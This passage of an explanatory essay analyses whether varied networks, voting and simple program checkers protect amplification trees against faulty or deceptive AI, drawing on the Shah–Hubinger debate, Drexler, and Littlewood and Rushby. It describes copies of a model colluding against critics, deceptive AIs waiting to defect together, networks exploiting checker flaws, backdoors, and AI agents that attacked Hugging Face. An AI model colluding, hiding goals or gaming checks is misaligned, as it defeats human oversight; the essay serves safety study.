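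Christiano had hoped to save computation by representing many predictors implicitly inside one network, or by using a special form of distillation. By 2018 he thought large implicit ensembles would probably fail, partly because even a million predictors would not be enough, though he wasn't confident of this. He also said he had offered ensembles as one possible solution and that his approach did not depend on them.

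### Why varied systems may find it hard to collude

A smaller group might be enough if its members can't coordinate a deception. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that developers can readily prevent collusion among highly capable question-answering systems, even if they can't trust any one of them. It lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five opposite ones that make it harder. The last column of the table below applies them to a tree of copies.

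| Easier to collude | Harder to collude | Tree with one network |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Many nodes |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector spoils it | Depends on whether one node can block an answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories or opposed goals | Identical weights |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe | Usually a fresh context for each call |
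| Everyone knows these circumstances | Few know them | Little context, but a copy may guess that the others are copies |

Drexler thinks good engineering leads to the middle column anyway. To get better answers, developers would have several different systems propose solutions and several different critics look for flaws. Each system would have fixed weights and no memory of earlier problems, and would receive only the information its task requires. If any one critic can expose a false answer, collusion works only if all of them take part. If each of ten critics has an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a false answer, it gets past all ten about one time in 1,000.

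A tree of copies can have most of these features, since developers can limit what each node reads and tell some nodes to act as critics. But its nodes all have the same weights. Copies with the same bad goal may not need to agree on a plan, because each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself.

Drexler considers a similar worst case, in which isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and decide to collude without communicating. He replies that such capable systems would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including judges and competitors, and would see that deception is risky. That reply doesn't apply to a tree of copies, because a copy would be right to expect its critics to share its disposition.

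Drexler's argument also assumes that developers can control what information the systems receive. OpenAI lacked that control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and those agents influenced one another through their message board. If all the networks learned the same bad goal, they would not be varied in the way his argument requires.

### What has to differ?

Two networks can differ in their seed (the random numbers that set the starting weights), their training data, their architecture or their developer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that people should always say what systems are homogeneous *in*. He expected future systems to share their algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning (further training that adapts a network to particular work), and he thought alignment depended significantly on fine-tuning. Hubinger, with whom he was debating, agreed only up to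 a point. He thought that once a network is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its goals. If Hubinger is right, two networks fine-tuned from the same base, one to handle firewalls and the other log files, would both have the base network's goals.

A new seed is the simplest change, but it may matter less as networks grow. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that the variance in a network's predictions on unseen examples, measured across repeated training runs, rises with the size of the network and then falls. In the same year, Adlam and Pennington divided the variance by source and found that in large networks, the part due to starting weights kept shrinking, while the part due to the choice of training examples levelled off. The remaining variance was small, on the order of 0.001. This suggests that developers of large networks would gain more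 from different data than from different seeds. But researchers don't agree on how to divide the variance, and the results may not hold for other architectures and tasks.

An average of this kind is also little affected by rare faults. If two networks give outputs between 0 and 1 and differ on only one input in a million, their average squared difference is at most a millionth, far below 0.001. Yet one of them could have a backdoor on those inputs that the other lacks.

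Whether using different networks would protect against bad goals depends largely on whether those goals arise at random in training. A participant in the 2020 debate thought they probably do, so retraining with a new seed would often give a different goal. Hubinger expected the goals to look random to people but to result from training's bias toward simple solutions, so new runs would produce much the same goals. Other research supports part of this view, as neural networks seem to be biased toward simple functions even before training.

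The network in the earlier example learned to aim for few alarms because well-defended systems raised few alarms in training. Retraining with a new seed or a different architecture would leave that pattern in the data, so the new network might learn the same shortcut. Adding training examples of well-defended systems that raised many alarms would be more likely to prevent this.

Networks from different developers differ in seed, data and often architecture, but the experiments on correlated errors showed that they still make many of the same mistakes. Competition may also make designs converge. One participant in the debate pointed out that almost all the warplanes of the First World War were biplanes and almost all those of the Second were monoplanes with metal skins. Another replied that the Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb at once because its leaders weren't sure which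 would work better. Developers may have to fund different designs deliberately, as that project did.

Variety among the networks in a tree can disappear between rounds of amplification. If three networks fill a tree and developers distil three successors from its answers, all three successors learn that tree's mistakes. To avoid this, developers could run three complete trees, each with its own network and its own successor, and compare only the answers at the roots. A fault shared by every node in one tree could still make its answer wrong, but comparing it with the other two answers would reveal the error unless those trees made the same mistake.

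### When is a weaker network worth adding?

The most accurate networks may also be the most alike. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied which language models to combine when developers can afford only a few calls per question. They treated questions with two possible answers and gave each model j a hidden score,

Z(j) = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ(j).

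U is a random quantity shared by all the models, such as how easy the question is, and ξ(j) is specific to one model. Both have standard normal distributions. A model errs when its hidden score falls below a threshold that depends on its accuracy. This is called a Gaussian copula. ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which differs from the correlation between errors used earlier.

If ρ is zero, the best choice is simply the most accurate models. If ρ is above zero and each model is right with probability α, the error rate has a floor even with unlimited models and the best possible way to combine them:

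Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. With models that are right 80 per cent of the time, the floor is 17.3 per cent if ρ is 0.8 and 9.2 per cent if it is 0.4. With models that are right 99 per cent of the time, it is 0.46 per cent or 0.012 per cent. Lower correlation roughly halves the floor in the first case and divides it by 40 in the second, so variety pays most among networks that are already accurate.

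Turkmen and colleagues also derived the value of adding model j to a group S. If a model's errors don't depend on which answer is right, the gain is

I(Y; X(j)) − I(X(j); X(S)) + I(E(j); E(S)).

I(A; B) is mutual information, the number of bits of information that A provides about B. Y is the right answer, X is the models' answers, and E is whether each model is wrong. The formula starts with the information the new model's answers provide about the right answer, subtracts the overlap between its answers and the group's, and adds back the overlap between their errors.

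An exact copy shows why the last term is necessary. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and always repeats its answer, the three terms for a second copy are 0.28, 1 and 0.72 bits. The gain is 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0, so the copy adds no information but does no harm. Without the last term, the gain would be −0.72 bits, and developers who relied on that figure would reject good models for agreeing with the group.

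In the medical test, twelve models answered 8,366 yes-or-no questions. The five most accurate models had a combined error rate of 17.0 per cent. The full formula also started with the two best models, both from OpenAI, but then added weaker ones from three other developers, and this group's error rate was 16.3 per cent. The version without the last term gave variety so much weight that it soon added models with accuracies of 66 and 67 per cent, and its group's error rate levelled off at around 17.3 per cent.

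The gain was small, since the best model alone erred only about 17 per cent of the time. The method also needs an answer key. Turkmen and colleagues used 80 per cent of the questions to learn which correct answer went with each pattern of model answers. With all 12 models there were 4,096 possible patterns, too many to learn well from the data, and the results got worse. Developers of an amplification tree have no answer key for the hardest questions, so they may have to use a simple vote.

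Adding weak networks to a simple majority vote can make it less accurate than the best network alone. Suppose three networks make independent errors, and the best one errs 1 per cent of the time. If the other two each err 5 per cent of the time, the majority errs about 0.35 per cent of the time, which is better than the best network alone. If they each err 10 per cent of the time, the majority errs 1.2 per cent of the time, which is worse. The break-even point is about 9 per cent.

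### The case for a single network

In the 2020 debate, Hubinger expected training an advanced AI to cost so much more than running it that most users would run copies. He also expected competitors to imitate a method that had already worked, and developers to use existing systems to build new ones, which would tend to be aligned or misaligned in the same way. He concluded that the AIs in use at any time would probably be all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree.

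Using the same network in every node has advantages. If the network is sound, the tree can't contain a hidden minority of hostile nodes. Developers also have only one set of weights to inspect, and a repair to those weights applies to every node at once.

Suppose p is 1 per cent and a thorough inspection finds an existing fault 90 per cent of the time. A single network then has a 0.1 per cent chance of entering the tree with an undetected fault. If developers split the same effort equally among three networks, and each third has an equal and independent chance of finding a fault, each inspection finds an existing fault only 54 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the three networks has an undetected fault is 1.4 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is 0.006 per cent.

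The safer arrangement depends on what a single bad network can do. If it can cause a disaster alone, for example by sending a password to an intruder, the one well-inspected network is about 14 times safer. If two good networks can always overrule it, the three networks are about 15 times safer, provided their faults are independent. Developers who use several networks should therefore let them vote on answers but not let any act without the others' approval.

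### Would copies give any warning?

Hubinger saw a serious drawback in homogeneity. A deceptive AI surrounded by different AIs may have to act early, because another system might act first or developers might replace it with one that has other goals. Copies that share a goal can wait until they are likely to succeed and then defect together, leaving people no smaller incident to learn from. Aligning the first advanced system would then be vital, because people couldn't count on correcting it later.

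Shah doubted that similarity makes coordination so easy. People are very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can conflict if each cares about its own situation, as copies in a tree might if each wanted a reward for its own answer. Hubinger agreed that AIs may have such preferences, but expected AIs to be much more alike than people are.

Shah also listed several ways a warning could come. An AI might be too incompetent to deceive well, or might try a deception and get caught. It might take a desperate risk because developers were about to replace it. A person or another AI might demonstrate that it was misaligned. Shah thought homogeneity makes only a demonstration by another AI less likely and has basically no effect on the other warnings, unless the systems' joint abilities jump suddenly from hardly any deception to a successful conspiracy. Hubinger replied that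 copies acting together are less likely to bungle an attempt, and that replacement threatens them less when the new system will probably share their goals.

Another participant argued that Hubinger's conclusion doesn't require a sudden jump. A ship's crew can grow steadily more mutinous but say nothing until it is strong enough to win, so the captain never sees a failed mutiny. Shah accepted this for attempts to take over the world but still expected smaller deceptions, like those that happen among people. Assuming that abilities grow without jumps and that capable AIs are widely used before anyone has solved the problem, he gave rough odds of 90 per cent for a crime such as embezzlement, 60 per cent for an incident with major damage, and 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world.

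Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning. Hubinger counted only harm done by a system in real use, while Shah also counted faults that researchers discover in the laboratory.

The attack on Hugging Face fits Shah's expectation better. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and they did not wait for a moment when nobody could stop them. But Hubinger's argument concerns AIs that hide a long-term goal, and the investigators did not establish that these agents had one.

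### A checker that is not a network

Developers can also keep one network in every node and add a completely different kind of checker, a short program that accepts or rejects the network's answers. This would be a two-channel system like those that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, with the network as the complex channel and the program as the simple, possibly perfect one.

They make a pessimistic assumption about the simple channel: if it is imperfect at all, it misses every failure of the complex one. Even so, the chance of a joint failure is at most

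C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B).

P(A) is the chance that the complex channel fails, and P(B) is the chance that the simple one is imperfect. C covers mistakes common to both, such as a misunderstanding of what the system should do. For a well-engineered system, the suggested values are one in 1,000 for both P(A) and P(B), and one in 100,000 for C. The bound is then about 1.1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from C.

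Suppose that every answer in the 85-node tree can go through such a checker, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of being imperfect. With p and q at 1 per cent and no voting, at least one node gives a wrong answer in 57.9 per cent of trees. A wrong answer gets past the checker in at most 0.1 per cent of those trees, or 0.06 per cent of all trees. The same checker serves every node, so its possible imperfection counts once rather than 85 times. Voting among copies could not reduce the share of trees with a wrong answer below 1 per cent, however many votes were taken.

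When the checker rejects an answer, the node can try again. A sound network will soon give a right answer. If the network is wrong on every call, no answer passes and the tree stops without one. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the checker turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which is usually less serious.

The multiplication could understate the risk if training rewarded the network for passing the check. The network might then learn to exploit a flaw in the checker, which would make its errors more common when the checker was imperfect. But a wrong answer could still get through only if the checker was imperfect, so the risk would stay below 0.1 per cent plus C.

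Such a checker is possible only if a subquestion has a precisely defined right answer that is easy to verify. In the company's tree, a program could check whether a backup is identical to the original, or whether the firewall rules let outside traffic reach a certain machine. For harder questions, the network could supply a proof with its answer. Littlewood and Rushby describe software in which a complicated program that nobody needs to trust searches for a proof and records each step, and a small trusted program checks the record. The trusted core of one proof program, HOL Light, is about 400 lines long, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved the core sound.

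No simple program can decide whether a log line looks suspicious, whether a summary is fair, or how best to split a question. These are matters of judgement, as is the root question of how to defend the company. If 60 of the 85 nodes have a checker and the other 25 do not, the tree still fails about 23 per cent of the time. Taking three votes at each unchecked node reduces this to 1.7 per cent, but the failure rate again cannot fall below 1 per cent, because a faulty network can do damage at any node without a checker.

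The checker also needs a formal description of its task, and according to Littlewood and Rushby, the main danger in this kind of verification is usually that this description is wrong. If the shared network writes it, a fault in the network's weights could leave out a vulnerable machine, and the checker would then approve any answer that fits the incomplete description. People or a fixed program should therefore write the description. Even then, the network and the checker might both rely on an out-of-date list of the company's servers, which is the kind of common mistake that C represents.

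The checker can also reject correct answers. If it did so once in 10,000 calls, it would raise 85 false alarms in a round of 850,000 calls. A false alarm in a nuclear plant can shut down the reactor unnecessarily, but in a tree it may require only another call, unless the checker rejects every correct answer to that question.

### Do different safety methods fail together?

Instead of using different networks, developers could combine amplification with other safety methods, but methods can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as early deception, collusion between AIs, and good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations.

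Three methods shared almost all their weaknesses: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. All three adjust a network after its general training on text, and they work only if judging an answer is easier than producing it. Using them together may therefore add less protection than one would expect from three methods.

Dung and Mai found a more promising pair in debate, where two AIs argue before a judge, and representation engineering, which detects and changes concepts inside a network. In their analysis, debate can expose early deception but is vulnerable to collusion, while the reverse is true of representation engineering. They conclude that a method with unusual weaknesses can deserve priority over one that fails less often, much as a weaker model from another family can be the better addition to a group.

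Dung and Mai are inconsistent about amplification. They count it among the methods with the fewest weaknesses, but they also write that AIs working on different subtasks may deceive people or collude. The favourable verdict is based partly on a version in which a person splits every task and the network has not been pretrained on text. In recent trees, pretrained language models split the tasks themselves, so these trees probably share more weaknesses with ordinary training than the verdict implies.

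The analysis rests on Dung and Mai's judgement rather than on experiments, and they call it highly exploratory. Six of the seven methods, including amplification, share the risk that a network may learn to behave well in training but generalize from it dangerously. The exception, Scientist AI, is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect these systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.
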